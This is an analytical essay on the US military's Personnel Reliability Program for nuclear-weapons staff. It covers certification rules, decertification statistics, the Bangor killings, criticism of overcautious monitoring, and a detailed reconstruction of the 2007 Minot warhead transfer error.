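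On the other hand, a score would treat similar candidates alike, and an inspector could check it. The certifying official's interests would also affect it less. A commander who is short of technicians has a reason to overlook problems. Fear of blame gives a commander a reason to reject any doubtful candidate, because a bad certification could end the commander's career while a needless rejection does it little harm.

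The Air Force appears to have had trouble with overly cautious screening. The 2024 edition of its manual warns officials that the program is not a "quality control tool" for rejecting people solely to avoid risk. Both the Department of the Air Force and the Department of Defense state that disqualification is not a punishment and doesn't necessarily reflect badly on a person's fitness for other work. Bases had also added their own rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked* reports that an earlier rewrite of the Air Force manual aimed to make these unnecessary and to clarify the standards for judging fitness.

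Having officials use their judgment within a common list of factors seems reasonable when there are so few cases of misuse to learn from. The weak point is consistency in who is admitted. Reviewing officials examine every proposed decertification, partly to keep standards uniform, but the manual does not require a similar review of each person certifying officials admit. Inspections cover the program more generally.

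### Interim certification

A unit may need someone before a background investigation is finished. The Department of Defense allows interim certification if the candidate has completed every other part of the screening and the request for the new investigation has already been submitted.

In the meantime, an older clearance has to provide some assurance. A candidate for a critical position needs either Secret eligibility from an investigation that closed in the past five years or Top Secret eligibility from one that closed in the past ten. A candidate for a controlled position needs only Secret eligibility from an investigation that closed in the past ten years. A break in service of more than two years disqualifies a candidate for either position.

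The ban on pairing two people with interim certification probably exists because both would have the same gap in their screening. Suppose one interim member in 50 has a serious problem that the pending investigation would reveal, and one fully certified member in 1,000 has a serious problem that screening missed. If the problems are unrelated, both partners would have a serious problem in one interim pair in 2,500 and one mixed pair in 50,000.

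The department also requires units to mark interim status on entry lists and on each person's badge or other entry credential, and to tell supervisors and entry controllers who has it. A guard can then stop two interim members from entering as a pair without knowing anything about their investigations.

### The Air Force's 2024 revision and its rules for guards

The Air Force's edition of the manual reprints the department's text and marks its own additions. The Department of the Air Force issued the current version on 3 April 2024 to replace one from September 2018. The revision brought in the Space Force and aimed to help certifying officials reach decisions more efficiently. The service gave no itemized list of changes, so some of the additions may date from the earlier edition. The most important differences from the department's text are these:

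- The Air Force grants no interim certification for controlled positions. For critical positions, it accepts an earlier Top Secret investigation for only five years instead of ten.
- Members enroll in continuous vetting, the government's ongoing checks on clearance holders, and submit a new security questionnaire every five years. The five-year clock can start from enrollment or from the signature on the last questionnaire, as well as from the end of an investigation.
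- Military members take a drug test every calendar year. People entering the program for the first time, or returning to nuclear work, take one within 30 duty days before or after certification.
- A positive test for illegal or unprescribed drugs is a further mandatory disqualifier if an investigation substantiates it.

Given the timing of the first drug test, someone could start nuclear work weeks before taking it. The extra disqualifier also seems to conflict with the department's rule that services may write procedures for the program but not add requirements. The disqualifier may change little in practice, because a certifying official could already remove such a person for loss of confidence.

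The Air Force also screens many people before they reach a nuclear base. A central cell at its personnel center reviews the records of active-duty members who have orders for a PRP job, normally within 60 days of their assignment notice. It can reject enlisted members up to technical sergeant and officers up to captain without consulting the commander who would receive them. Those who pass still need a check of their newer records, an interview and formal certification when they arrive.

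A central cell is appealing partly because of the volume of work. Hawkins, in *AETC nuclear integration team lays foundation for unit personnel reliability assurance programs*, reports that units in the Air Force's training command average 2,500 PRP packages a year. Early screening can also spare people a pointless move. But the cell rejects people based on their files, without the personal knowledge that is supposed to justify relying on a commander's common sense.

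The Air Force's separate standard for guards, Arming and Use of Force, applies to everyone in the security forces career field. Other Air Force personnel in nuclear jobs come under the PRP. People outside the PRP therefore fill many of the guard posts that the department classes as controlled. The Air Force considers the two programs functionally the same but runs them differently.

The Department of the Air Force's *Arming and Use of Force* (January 2025) changed the standard again. Guards must be U.S. citizens with Secret eligibility, and their commanders judge them by the same suitability factors. All guards now submit a new security questionnaire every five years, whether or not they work with nuclear weapons. Those with nuclear duties take a drug test every year, and the others are tested at random.

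The guards' rules are looser in one respect. An armed guard whose last investigation is more than five years old may perform nuclear duties on an interim basis, before a new investigation is finished, if the guard has submitted a new questionnaire and the commander has reviewed it and found no unreasonable risk. The Air Force allows no interim certification for crane operators and others in controlled positions under the PRP.

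In October 2025 the Department of the Air Force published a version of the guards' instruction with additions for Europe and Africa. It did not change the reliability chapter, because commands may not supplement it. The Defense Department's manual last changed in May 2022, and those updates were only administrative. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's new name, the Department of War, still showed that version as in force in July 2026.

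## Watching certified people and removing them

A person who is reliable when certified may not remain so. Abrams cites a study of 11,000 naval enlistees in which the Navy discharged about one in 12 for psychiatric illness during their first enlistment. He also cites a 1963 finding that the Navy's most potentially dangerous situations had involved people who showed no sign of disturbance when they first took up sensitive duties. The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) therefore relies on continuing evaluation for as long as a person is certified.

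### Who does the watching

The Department of Defense makes the certifying official responsible for continuing evaluation. That official must observe members often and consistently, and consider their behavior off duty as well as at work. An official with 100 members cannot personally watch them all off duty, so much of the information has to come from others.

Supervisors see members every day, so they are well placed to notice lateness, mistakes or a change in mood. Members must report anything about themselves that might affect their reliability. A technician whose father has just died should say so, and the official can take him off nuclear duties for a while. Members must also report such things about each other. A colleague who lives in the same barracks may know that the technician has started drinking at night when his day-shift supervisor does not.

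When treatment, medication or short-term stress might impair someone's work, the PRP clinician notifies the certifying official, who decides whether to remove the person until the problem passes. The official has less discretion in some cases. Suspected suicidal behavior leads to suspension until the person has a mental health assessment, and an alcohol-related incident or a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder leads to at least a suspension.

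Clinicians keep some facts from commanders, presumably so that people will still ask for help. A victim of sexual assault can choose to report it confidentially, and the clinician can then have the victim suspended without revealing why. After other traumas, the clinician tells the commander the diagnosis and treatment but not what happened.

Members must agree to let certifying officials and clinicians review records from on and off duty, including medical, police and employment records and credit reports. These records matter most for people whom nobody in the unit sees regularly, such as a National Guard member who spends most of the year in a civilian job. The certifying official must be as confident in that person as in everyone else, and must write a plan for achieving this. Only a general or admiral of at least one star, or a civilian of equivalent rank, may approve the plan, and a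 Pentagon office reviews all such exceptions every year. After a period without observation, the official can interview the person again, call the civilian employer, order a drug test, or check medical, criminal and credit records.

Abrams examined this arrangement in 1986 and thought it weak. He found no formal monitoring system and no regular review of members. The program relied on colleagues and supervisors, and he expected inertia, camaraderie and peer pressure to keep many of them from giving honest assessments. Commanders also had reasons to overlook problems. In 1969 an Air Force major admitted that he had kept three men on nuclear guard duty after learning that they had dangerous psychiatric problems, because he was short of staff. Abrams wanted outside consultants, especially psychiatrists, to evaluate everyone periodically. The services have since added more scheduled checks, such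 as reinvestigations every five years, but the Department of Defense still doesn't require regular psychiatric evaluations.

### Suspension, decertification and reinstatement

The Department of Defense distinguishes temporary from permanent removal and makes it much easier to take someone off duty than to reinstate a decertified person.

| Step | Who decides | Time limits | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
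| Suspension | Certifying official | Up to 3 months, extendable in 3-month steps to a year | The person leaves PRP duty, and decertification does not begin |
| Decertification | Certifying official | Written reasons to the person within 15 work days | The case goes to the reviewing official |
| Review | Reviewing official | Findings to the person within 15 work days | Approval makes the removal a permanent record |
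| Reinstatement | Head of the military department or defense agency | None | The person goes through the full initial screening again |

Many people can recommend a suspension, but only the certifying official can order one. The official must tell both the member and the member's supervisor the reason for it. A suspension is not a finding that someone is unreliable, so the official can act on a concern immediately and investigate afterward.

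Before approving a decertification, the reviewing official may ask the clinician, the personnel office or the member for more information. If the certifying and reviewing officials both use all the time they are allowed, decertification takes about six weeks, or longer if the second 15-day limit starts only when the review is finished. The department does not let anyone who fails the standards stay in a PRP job, so the certifying official would presumably suspend the member in the meantime.

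A decertified person can return only if the reason for removal no longer exists. Someone removed for alcohol use disorder must complete at least intensive outpatient treatment, comply strictly with a year of aftercare, and get a favorable prognosis from the PRP clinician. An official must then request reinstatement in writing and justify it.

In early 2016, the Air Force moved its guards from the PRP to the separate Arming and Use of Force standard. During the move, it reviewed 3,167 guards whom the PRP had earlier decertified or rejected, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office. The Air Force found that 2,628 of them, or 83 percent, could regain eligibility. The other 539 had to retrain for a different job or leave the service.

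Some of the guards had since recovered from an illness or injury, and others had been excluded under rules the Air Force had since dropped, such as one about poor job performance after hypnosis. The Air Force was also short of qualified guards, which gave it a reason to be generous. So 83 percent isn't necessarily the share of original decisions that were wrong, but many of these people had probably stayed out of nuclear work longer than their problems required.

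### How many people the program removed

The fullest public record of removals is a series that Abrams compiled from the Defense Department's annual reports for 1975 to 1990. These are some of the years:

| Year | People in the PRP | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
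| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1989 | 76,588 | 2,392 | 3.1% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

People usually stay in the program for more than a year, so a member's overall chance of removal is higher than these annual rates. In his 1986 study, Abrams used the rates for 1975 to 1984 to estimate that about 18 percent of members would lose certification over four years of service. The same calculation with the 1990 rate gives about 12 percent.

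Abrams also broke down the removals by cause. He gives a total of 66,503 for the 16 years, but his figures by cause and his yearly figures both add up to 66,133, so the printed total looks like a misprint. The shares below are based on 66,133.

| Cause | People removed, 1975–1990 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court-martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16% |
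| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

The rate of removal fell by almost half between 1983 and 1986. Supervisors might have become laxer and reported less, or screening might have improved, so that fewer unsuitable people got in. People might also have used fewer drugs, because the military introduced widespread urine tests and a "zero tolerance" policy in 1981.

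Abrams favored drug testing as the main cause of the drop in removals and saw no evidence of laxer monitoring. The breakdown of removals by reason supports him. Laxer monitoring or better screening should have reduced most kinds of removal together, but removals for alcohol abuse increased while those for drugs fell sharply. Surveys across the military also found much less drug use. Among those aged 18 to 25, the share who had used a drug in the past 30 days fell from nearly 40 percent in 1980 to about 14 percent in 1985. The removal rate didn't drop until 1984, but that delay is plausible because new tests catch more drug users at first and deter drug use later.

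Drug testing probably isn't the whole explanation. Removals for psychiatric and behavioral problems fell from about 1.0 percent of everyone in the program in 1975 to 0.8 percent in 1990, even though their share of all removals rose from about 24 percent to 27 percent. Urine tests can't easily account for that fall, so better screening or laxer monitoring may have played some part. It is hard to tell which, because supervisors who stop reporting problems leave no record of it.

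Far fewer figures are public for the years after 1990. GAO reported in 1992 that permanent removals had been under 4 percent a year for the past several years. It later reported that 10,603 people held PRP certification at the end of 2016, including 5,919 in the Air Force, but gave no count of removals. Another 36,464 people came under the Air Force's standard for guards. That standard covers guards at every base, so adding the two numbers would overstate how many people work with nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense still requires each service to report its decertifications by cause every year, so official annual figures should exist.

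### How many of those removed were dangerous

Because saboteurs are rare, most rejections at screening would be false alarms. Their rarity also limits what can be learned from the number of people removed later. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in 10,000 of the 66,510 people in the 1990 program, or about seven, would deliberately misuse a weapon, and that continuing evaluation catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 3 percent of everyone else. It would then flag about 2,000 people, of whom five or six would have misused a weapon.

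The process would then flag about 2,000 people, of whom only about five would be dangerous, and it would miss one or two dangerous people. A flagged person would be about 27 times as likely to be dangerous as a member chosen at random, but removing everyone flagged would mean removing about 375 other people for each dangerous one. The number flagged is close to the 1,900 people the military removed in 1990, but a program with no potential saboteurs could have removed nearly as many.

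It would be a mistake to conclude that almost all the real removals were errors. Most concerned drugs, drink, misconduct or poor work, and these are good reasons to keep someone away from a nuclear weapon even if that person would never sabotage one. Such problems are also far more common than murderous intent and easier to see. If 3 percent of members have a serious impairment, and the process catches 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest, most flags are correct:

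| | Deliberate misuse | Impairment |
|---|---|---|
| People with the problem | About 7 | About 2,000 |
| Correctly flagged | About 5 | About 1,600 |
| Wrongly flagged | About 2,000 | About 650 |
| Missed | 1 or 2 | About 400 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.3% | 71% |

The same program can therefore be reasonably good at filtering out impaired people but very poor at detecting saboteurs. Its removals mostly measure how well it handles impairment.

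The 1990 figure of 1,900 is the number of people removed over the whole year, some of them for reasons such as poor motivation. It doesn't support Abrams's stronger claim that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. If people who were later removed had been unfit for an average of six months beforehand, about 950 such people would have been on duty on a typical day. The full total would also include unfit people who were never caught, who aren't counted in the statistics.

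### The killings at Bangor

In just over a year, four men with links to the submarine base at Bangor, Washington, killed themselves or other people. Abrams reports that all four had held PRP certification. One was the *Alaska* technician who murdered an elderly couple in July 1989. In August police arrested a commander who had stabbed a man and a woman to death. He had previously led a submarine group at Bangor. The other two cases are the most useful test of peer reporting, because colleagues had seen warning signs.

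Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself with his rifle in a guard tower at Bangor's weapons facility on 14 January 1989. For weeks he had talked about suicide, pierced his arms with needle and thread, and said he was the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. Sauter's *Navy eyes evaluations for nuclear clearances* adds that Jelly had put a string noose around his neck and loaded his rifle improperly on guard. Apparently nobody told the personnel reliability program officials, and he had continued to guard nuclear warheads.

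Shyam Drizpaul was a 23-year-old fire-control technician on the submarine *Michigan*. According to the official account, he shot and killed two crewmates in their living quarters, killed a pawnshop clerk while trying to get another pistol, wounded her brother, and then killed himself. A lawyer for his family disputed this and said Drizpaul had been murdered. The Navy found that people around him had known he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but his superiors had not heard about any of this.

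Drizpaul's shootings almost certainly took place in January 1990, though sources differ. Abrams gives the date as 15 January 1990 and cites newspaper coverage from that week. Sauter, who was writing roughly a week after the shootings, describes Jelly's death and the July 1989 murders as events of the past year. GAO's 1992 review dates all three incidents covered by the Navy's later investigation, evidently including Drizpaul's shootings, to 1989.

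According to Sauter, the technician in the *Alaska* case had been a prime suspect in the unsolved killing of his girlfriend before he joined the Navy. He passed the background checks because police had never arrested or charged him. Such an allegation can count against a candidate today, but only if the certifying official learns of it.

The Navy replied that such failures were rare. It had removed 436 people in 1988, less than 2 percent of the 25,340 it had cleared, and an official called the violence at Bangor "an aberration". He also said that nobody cleared by the PRP had ever sabotaged or stolen a nuclear device or tried to fire one without authority. This is reassuring about the whole system of controls, but it is weak evidence of the PRP's own contribution, because codes, locks and the two-person rule also protected the weapons, and there may have been very few would-be saboteurs to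 stop.

If the Navy and the Defense Department counted people in the same way, the other services together removed about 3.2 percent of their members in 1988, compared with the Navy's 1.7 percent. Sailors may have been more reliable, or the Navy may have been worse at finding out about problems.

### GAO's review of peer reporting

The Bangor cases can't show how often peer reporting works, because a problem that a colleague reports in time rarely makes the news. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) reports that the Defense Department official who oversaw nuclear matters told auditors that peer reporting was "rarely a factor" in alerting supervisors to potential problems. The department's directive at the time didn't require peer reporting. Abrams wrote in 1986 that members were responsible for reporting each other, but he cited the Air Force's rules as well as the department's,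 so the duty may have varied between services.

Jelly's fellow servicemen told investigators that they hadn't reported his talk of suicide because he was always "joking around". The Navy found that people were generally reluctant to inform on colleagues. It also concluded that continuing evaluation had clearly failed in Drizpaul's case.

People are reluctant to report a friend because he will probably lose his duties and the rest of the team will have to cover his shifts, while most people who talk strangely never hurt anyone. Colleagues who break the rules themselves have even more reason to keep quiet, as later cases of exam cheating and drug rings showed.

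GAO found that the Army required new background investigations every five years for everyone in a critical position, and the Air Force required them for military members in such positions. The Navy didn't require them. Once a sailor had joined the program, the Navy relied mainly on the people around him to notice and report problems.

The auditors also found that at some sites the PRP monitors, who collect information from clinics and personnel offices, had no formal training. At one site, six of the 54 files examined showed drug use before military service, and one of those six people had admitted to using marijuana 20 to 30 times. The files did not record why the certifying officials had accepted these people. GAO visited only four sites and then stopped its fieldwork because the department was already rewriting the directive, so its findings are more reliable as examples of what could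 go wrong than as a measure of how often it did.

The draft directive required members to report colleagues whose behavior suggested declining reliability, and warned that staying silent might cast doubt on their own reliability. The duty to report remains in force. It may help someone who wants to report a friend but needs an excuse, but it also gives a member who has already stayed silent for a month a reason to remain silent, because a late report could reveal the delay.

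### The burden of watching

By 2010 critics were complaining about the opposite problem. For the Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011), a task force of advisers to the Defense Secretary visited nuclear bases and headquarters in late 2010. The task force supported the program's purpose but thought the Air Force ran it badly.

The Defense Department asked commanders to ensure there was "no reasonable doubt" about a person's reliability. The board found that, in practice, the Air Force tried to remove all doubt. When the task force asked commanders what the department's standard was, none of them quoted it. If base doctors referred someone to an outside clinic for any reason, that person automatically lost PRP status and had to report back to the base's medical staff to regain it. The department required only a follow-up after treatment.

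Inspections made this worse, because the guidance on medical conditions was vague. When an inspector interpreted it strictly at one base, the inspection report circulated and other bases treated that interpretation as a new rule. Inspectors also questioned commanders about people their predecessors had certified. Some reviews went back as far as a high school football injury. The board noted that under the drug abuse rules, someone could permanently lose certification for taking three over-the-counter pills when the package said two.

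The most serious effect was understaffing. A typical unit had at most 90 percent of its authorized staff, and it was not unusual for another 10 percent to be suspended, many of them because of approved medical care. A unit with 100 posts might then have about 80 people to do the work. The board pointed out that the Air Force was accepting the risk that an exhausted guard or technician would make a serious mistake in order to avoid the risk that routine treatment, such as a dental filling, had left someone unfit for duty.

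Air Force bases spent nearly 38,000 hours running the program in 2012, but that figure leaves out the work lost when people were suspended. If a tenth of the 12,000 airmen in the program had been suspended at any one time, the Air Force would have lost about 48,000 hours of their nuclear work in a single 40-hour week. Not every unit had that many suspensions, and suspended people could do other jobs, but the lost staff time could easily have exceeded the time spent running the program.

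Automatic suspension may also discourage people from seeking care. An airman who sees a counselor about heavy drinking can expect to be suspended from his duties for a time, which he can avoid by saying nothing. If enough people stay silent, those running the program will miss the problems they most need to find. It is hard to measure how many do this, because people who avoid a clinic leave no medical record of it. The effect is plausible enough that any system of this kind should try to limit what people lose by asking for help.

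Abrams and the Defense Science Board disagreed about who should watch certified people. Abrams, a physician, wanted trained outsiders because commanders might be under the same stresses as their staff. The board thought that medical staff already dominated the program and that commanders and supervisors should make the judgments because they knew their people. There is some support for both views. The major who kept three unstable guards on duty shows that a commander short of staff may keep unfit people, and the suspensions for dental work show that people may be removed for minor reasons when nobody wants to answer for a risk. The rules intend clinicians to supply the medical facts and an accountable commander to decide, which seems sensible if inspectors let commanders use their judgment.

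### The Air Force's reply and the reforms

The Air Force largely accepted the criticism. In June 2011 Major General Garrett Harencak, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, called the program "overly bureaucratic", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He blamed units that had added layers of oversight to pass inspections. Kristensen writes in *Defense Science Board*, a commentary on the board's report, that some units in Europe with fewer than 150 people received 80 or 90 inspectors at a time.

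In 2014, two reviews ordered by the Defense Secretary again found the reliability programs too complex and burdensome. GAO reports that inspectors were going through hundreds of personnel and medical files at a time and had cited units for filling in a form in the wrong color of ink. One person's mistake could result in an unsatisfactory rating for a whole submarine or air wing.

The Defense Department then made several changes:

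- It reduced the program's requirements to nine essential elements, one of which is continuous monitoring by peers, supervisors and the commander.
- It dropped "temporary decertification", which officials had been required to impose as soon as they received information that even appeared to be disqualifying.
- It lengthened the interval between inspections from 18 months to 24.
- It told inspectors to rely less on files and more on interviews in which staff explain how they would handle a given situation.

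Air Force inspectors now check files only if interviews show that staff don't know the procedures. The Navy also samples the health records of people it has recently certified or reinstated. The Navy's approach seems safer, because someone can describe a procedure correctly in an interview and still not follow it.

Officials at a nuclear wing that had recently been inspected told GAO that the less adversarial inspections had made people more comfortable disclosing problems and mistakes. This was only one wing's early reaction, and the Air Force had not yet reviewed how well its new standard for guards was working. Still, the change was in the right direction, because commanders at Bangor had lacked information that colleagues already had and that more file checks would not have revealed.

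## The 2007 Minot incident: six nuclear missiles flown by mistake

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber took off from Minot, an Air Force base in North Dakota, and carried six nuclear warheads about 1,400 miles to Barksdale, a bomber base in Louisiana. The crew thought all 12 cruise missiles under the wings had dummy payloads. The airmen who had fetched the missiles from storage worked in a team and were in the PRP, but these two controls did not prevent an honest mistake.

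*Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, by Major General Raaberg, gives the fullest account. Raaberg served at Air Combat Command, which ran the bombers, and interviewed more than 70 witnesses in September 2007. Jane Vaynman waited two years to get the report under the Freedom of Information Act, as she recounts in *Minot AFB Investigation, meet FOIA* on Arms Control Wonk. The Air Force blacked out the names, so it is not always clear who did what.

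### How the wrong missiles got onto the schedule

The Air Force was retiring its Advanced Cruise Missiles and moving them to Barksdale. Technicians at Minot were supposed to replace each missile's warhead with a dummy before it left. A B-52 then carried the missiles on two pylons, six under each wing. The Air Force chose these "tactical ferry" flights over ground shipment because they would complete the move in eight months instead of 24 and save $1.6 million.

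The original plan for 30 August named pylons G2377 and G2203. In mid-August, supervisors replaced G2203 with G2358, whose missiles had parts closer to their expiration dates. Technicians prepared G2358 and left the warheads in G2203. Schedulers recorded the swap in a detailed job list but not in the slides supervisors used day to day.

The next week's slides wrongly listed G2203 for the flight. An officer signed them, and the error spread to the wing's printed schedule. Supervisors came to planning meetings with blank notebooks and relied on slides prepared by a very junior airman. On 23 August they rushed their last meeting before the move because of a planned power cut. Someone from the handling shop wrote down G2203 and copied it onto the shop's whiteboard.

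The handlers who fetched G2203 were therefore following a schedule. Raaberg summed up the supervisors' failure as "too much trust and no verification".

### The two days, hour by hour

These times come from U.S. Air Force briefing slides and from Raaberg. The slides list the pylons as leaving storage in the evening, but Raaberg's times show that this is a misprint for the morning.

| Time | Event |
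|---|---|
| **29 August, Minot** | |
| 8:20 a.m. | Handlers open one shelter and bring out G2377, which holds dummies |
| 8:49 a.m. | They open another shelter |
| 9:12 a.m. | They tow out G2203, which holds six warheads |
| 9:25–9:44 a.m. | The control center approves the move, and drivers tow both pylons to the bomber |
| 10:14 a.m.–5:12 p.m. | A loading crew attaches the pylons |
| **30 August, Minot** | |
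| 6:45 a.m. | The aircrew arrives |
| 8:40 a.m. | The bomber takes off |
| **30 August, Barksdale** | |
| 11:23 a.m. | The bomber lands |
| 7:20–8:37 p.m. | Munitions crews unload the pylons |
| 8:37–8:50 p.m. | They discover the warheads and set up security |
| 8:50–11:00 p.m. | They move the pylon into secure storage |

About 35 hours and 40 minutes passed between G2203 leaving its shelter and Barksdale setting up proper security. Officials usually round this to 36 hours.

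The loading crew worked on the pylons for seven hours without noticing anything wrong. According to Raaberg, the crew's manuals didn't require a payload check. The crew checked that each missile's arming device showed a white "S" for safe, but a dummy would presumably show the same "S" as a safe warhead.

The bomber then stood overnight on the flight line, which had only ordinary military protection because nobody knew the warheads needed more. At a press conference that October, Major General Richard Newton said that the weapons "were always secure at all times" but conceded that their protection was "not up to the standards that we would have liked" (U.S. Department of Defense, *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon, Arlington, Va*, 2007). At a February 2008 hearing, another general agreed that nuclear weapons on a flight line call for extra guards and that Minot had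 posted none (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Air Force Nuclear Security*, 2008).

The crew could not have armed or launched the missiles in flight, but could have dropped them in an emergency. A crew that thinks it is carrying dummies might do that more readily. When Senator Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, asked whether a dropped missile could scatter plutonium, the Air Force's witnesses weren't sure. The Air Force later wrote that an aircraft accident had a "very small, albeit not zero" chance of releasing plutonium from this type of warhead.

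After landing, the bomber sat on the ramp for about nine hours. The Barksdale crew that came for the missiles checked the payloads, found the warheads and reported them. The Air Force told Defense Secretary Robert Gates early the next morning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Taking Stock of Nukes*.

### The five procedural breakdowns

Newton listed five breakdowns, all at Minot. If the people responsible had followed the procedures, any one of the four payload or status checks should have revealed the error.

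| What the procedure required | Who failed to do it | What it would have shown or done |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect every missile in a shelter on opening it | Handling team | Warhead labels on G2203's missiles |
| Finish that inspection before hitching up a pylon | Tow crew | Kept G2203 in place until the inspection was complete |
| Verify the payload before towing | Tow crew | The same warhead labels |
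| Look up each pylon's status before approving the move | Munitions control center | A record that G2203 still held warheads |
| Check all the missiles on both pylons before flight | The bomber's radar navigator | Warheads under the left wing |

Someone checks a missile's payload by shining a flashlight through a small diamond-shaped window and reading a label inside. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) says inspecting a shelter takes about 45 minutes. The second shelter held five pylons, and the team towed out G2203 after roughly 22 minutes. Raaberg thought the sergeants might have looked for damage or fuel leaks but was sure they had not had time for the full inspection. The man in charge said he had told two colleagues to check G2203. One of them, who was new to the job, denied this, and Raaberg found him credible.

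Hitching up during the inspection saved time, and the Defense Science Board found crews had gradually made it their normal practice. Some witnesses said a driver who did this could skip his own payload check if he confirmed that others had done theirs. Raaberg found no credible evidence that either driver had received such confirmation. G2377's driver admitted skipping the check because he was "under the impression that this package for sure was Tac Ferry". He was right about his own pylon, but the same assumption would have seemed just as good a reason to skip the check on the other one.

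The control center had a tracking program that would have shown the warheads immediately. The controller on duty said nobody had trained him to look up a ferry pylon's status when it moved, and his supervisor confirmed that he had never trained his controllers to do this. Elsewhere in his report, Raaberg wrote that controllers had been taught to use the program, which is hard to reconcile with the two men's testimony.

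The navigator looked at one missile, on the right pylon, and found a dummy. Checking one of the 12 missiles at random would have given an even chance of finding a warhead, and checking one on each side would have guaranteed it. The navigator claimed to have been trained to make only a spot check, and some members of the Barksdale squadron thought this had become a habit there. The squadron had also sent the smallest crew allowed, so there was no second weapons-qualified navigator to share the check.

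G2377 also had a visible marking, two sheets of paper reading "TAC FERRY PACKAGE", one on each side, and G2203 had none. Minot had once used placards on several sides and orange cones. Marking the dummies is sensible in principle, because a lost sign then makes a harmless missile look dangerous, not the other way around. But it relies on people noticing that a sign is missing, and nobody did, which Raaberg called "simply baffling".

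Two other safeguards might have helped. Bomber units had stopped requiring a signed change of custody, with serial numbers, each time weapons passed from one crew to another. Units that handled warheads for land-based missiles still required it. The Defense Science Board also believed that the crew chief at the aircraft had to verify the payloads before accepting them, although Newton did not count this among his five breakdowns. The board found that crews were confused about the rules. Their checklists required them to "verify" the payload, but some did not think this meant physically looking at it.

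### Why certified people working in teams missed it

Raaberg blamed training, discipline, supervision and leadership. Neither he nor the Defense Science Board analyzed the incident as a failure of the two-person rule or the PRP, but their evidence suggests why both controls did so little to prevent it.

The PRP mostly removes people for drugs, drink, misconduct and psychological trouble. None of these explains what happened at Minot, where all 77 drug tests on the people involved were negative. Negligence is also a ground for removal, and there had been warnings of it. A sergeant on the handling team had failed a surprise test of shelter entry and missile checks on 25 June, about two months earlier. Raaberg also described a sergeant on the team with two letters of reprimand, one for not following a checklist. The names are blacked out, so these could be the same sergeant.

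A stricter commander might have taken that sergeant off nuclear duty, but that probably would not have been enough. Raaberg estimated at the hearing that about 10 people had failed to follow the handling procedures and another 10 to 15 had contributed to the scheduling errors. The PRP assesses people one at a time, but much of what went wrong came from shared habits and a shared schedule.

The two-person rule requires a partner who can recognize a wrong act. The handlers worked as a group, and Raaberg did not report that anyone had been alone with pylon G2203 in the shelter. But they all believed its missiles carried dummy warheads, so towing it to the ferry aircraft on the scheduled day looked correct and gave no partner a reason to intervene.

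The shared belief that the missiles carried dummy warheads doesn't fully explain the error, because skipping the inspection was itself wrong, and the people in the shelter could see that nobody had a flashlight out. They apparently didn't object because they thought the inspection would only confirm what they already believed. The crew at Barksdale presumably expected dummies too, but it looked and found the real warheads. The error was still detectable, but the false belief took away the reason to look for it, and only a crew that checks regardless of what it expects to find is protected against such a mistake.

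One person at Minot, a maintenance chief, knew that G2203 wasn't ready. While the team was at the shelters, she told the assistant head of the handling shop by phone that it had never been through her shop. He promised to get back to her. The first schedule he opened did not list G2203, which supported her account. He then called the team at the shelter, where someone told him that he had the wrong schedule. Another schedule and the shop's whiteboard both listed G2203, and he let the move go ahead without calling her back. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped it if he had called.

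Her knowledge came from the work itself. The sources used to overrule her had probably all copied the same mistaken slides, so their agreement was weak evidence. She also had no way to halt the move from her own shop. If her objection had automatically stopped the tow until someone looked inside a missile, the warheads would have stayed at Minot.

Because everyone treated G2203 as harmless, presumably nobody enforced the two-person rule by maintaining a no-lone zone around it for the rest of the journey. A mechanic with ordinary access to the flight line could have been alone with six warheads that night and would have had no reason to suspect it.

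### An isolated failure or a long decline

Newton told reporters that this was an "isolated incident" involving a limited number of airmen, and that the procedures were sound. He also said that adherence to weapons-handling standards had eroded at both bases. A reporter objected that erosion sounded gradual, not one-off. Others asked several times what reasons the airmen had given for skipping the checks. Newton kept answering that they had lacked attention to detail, which describes the failure without explaining it. He also said the airmen had been trained, but the controller had testified that he hadn't been trained to make the check he missed.

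Raaberg's findings support an explanation that is partly local and partly institutional. He thought Minot had well-prepared aircrews but poor maintenance scheduling, while Barksdale had the opposite. The mission relied on Minot's scheduling and a Barksdale aircrew. He believed a Minot aircrew would have prevented the flight, and Barksdale's maintenance staff would have caught the scheduling error. Barksdale's bomber crews had turned almost entirely to conventional missions, and the crew that flew the warheads had never touched a real cruise missile. The instructor pilot was not qualified for nuclear missions, although the order for the ferry flights required it.

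The Defense Science Board looked further back. Its task force, under the retired general Larry Welch, concluded that the problems had developed over more than a decade as the military paid less attention to nuclear weapons after the Cold War. It pointed to several changes:

- In 1992 the Air Force abolished the Strategic Air Command and divided its missiles, bombers and tankers among three commands that had other priorities.
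- In 1990 a two-star general held the most senior Air Staff post devoted mainly to nuclear matters. By 2007 it was a colonel.
- B-52 crews and weapons handlers estimated that they spent only 5 to 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission.
- New B-52 crews got one nuclear session in a simulator and no nuclear training flights.

Official reviews had given similar warnings in 1995, 1998 and 2006, with little lasting effect. Welch told the Senate that the military usually corrected the problems his task force found, but that the corrections "didn't endure".

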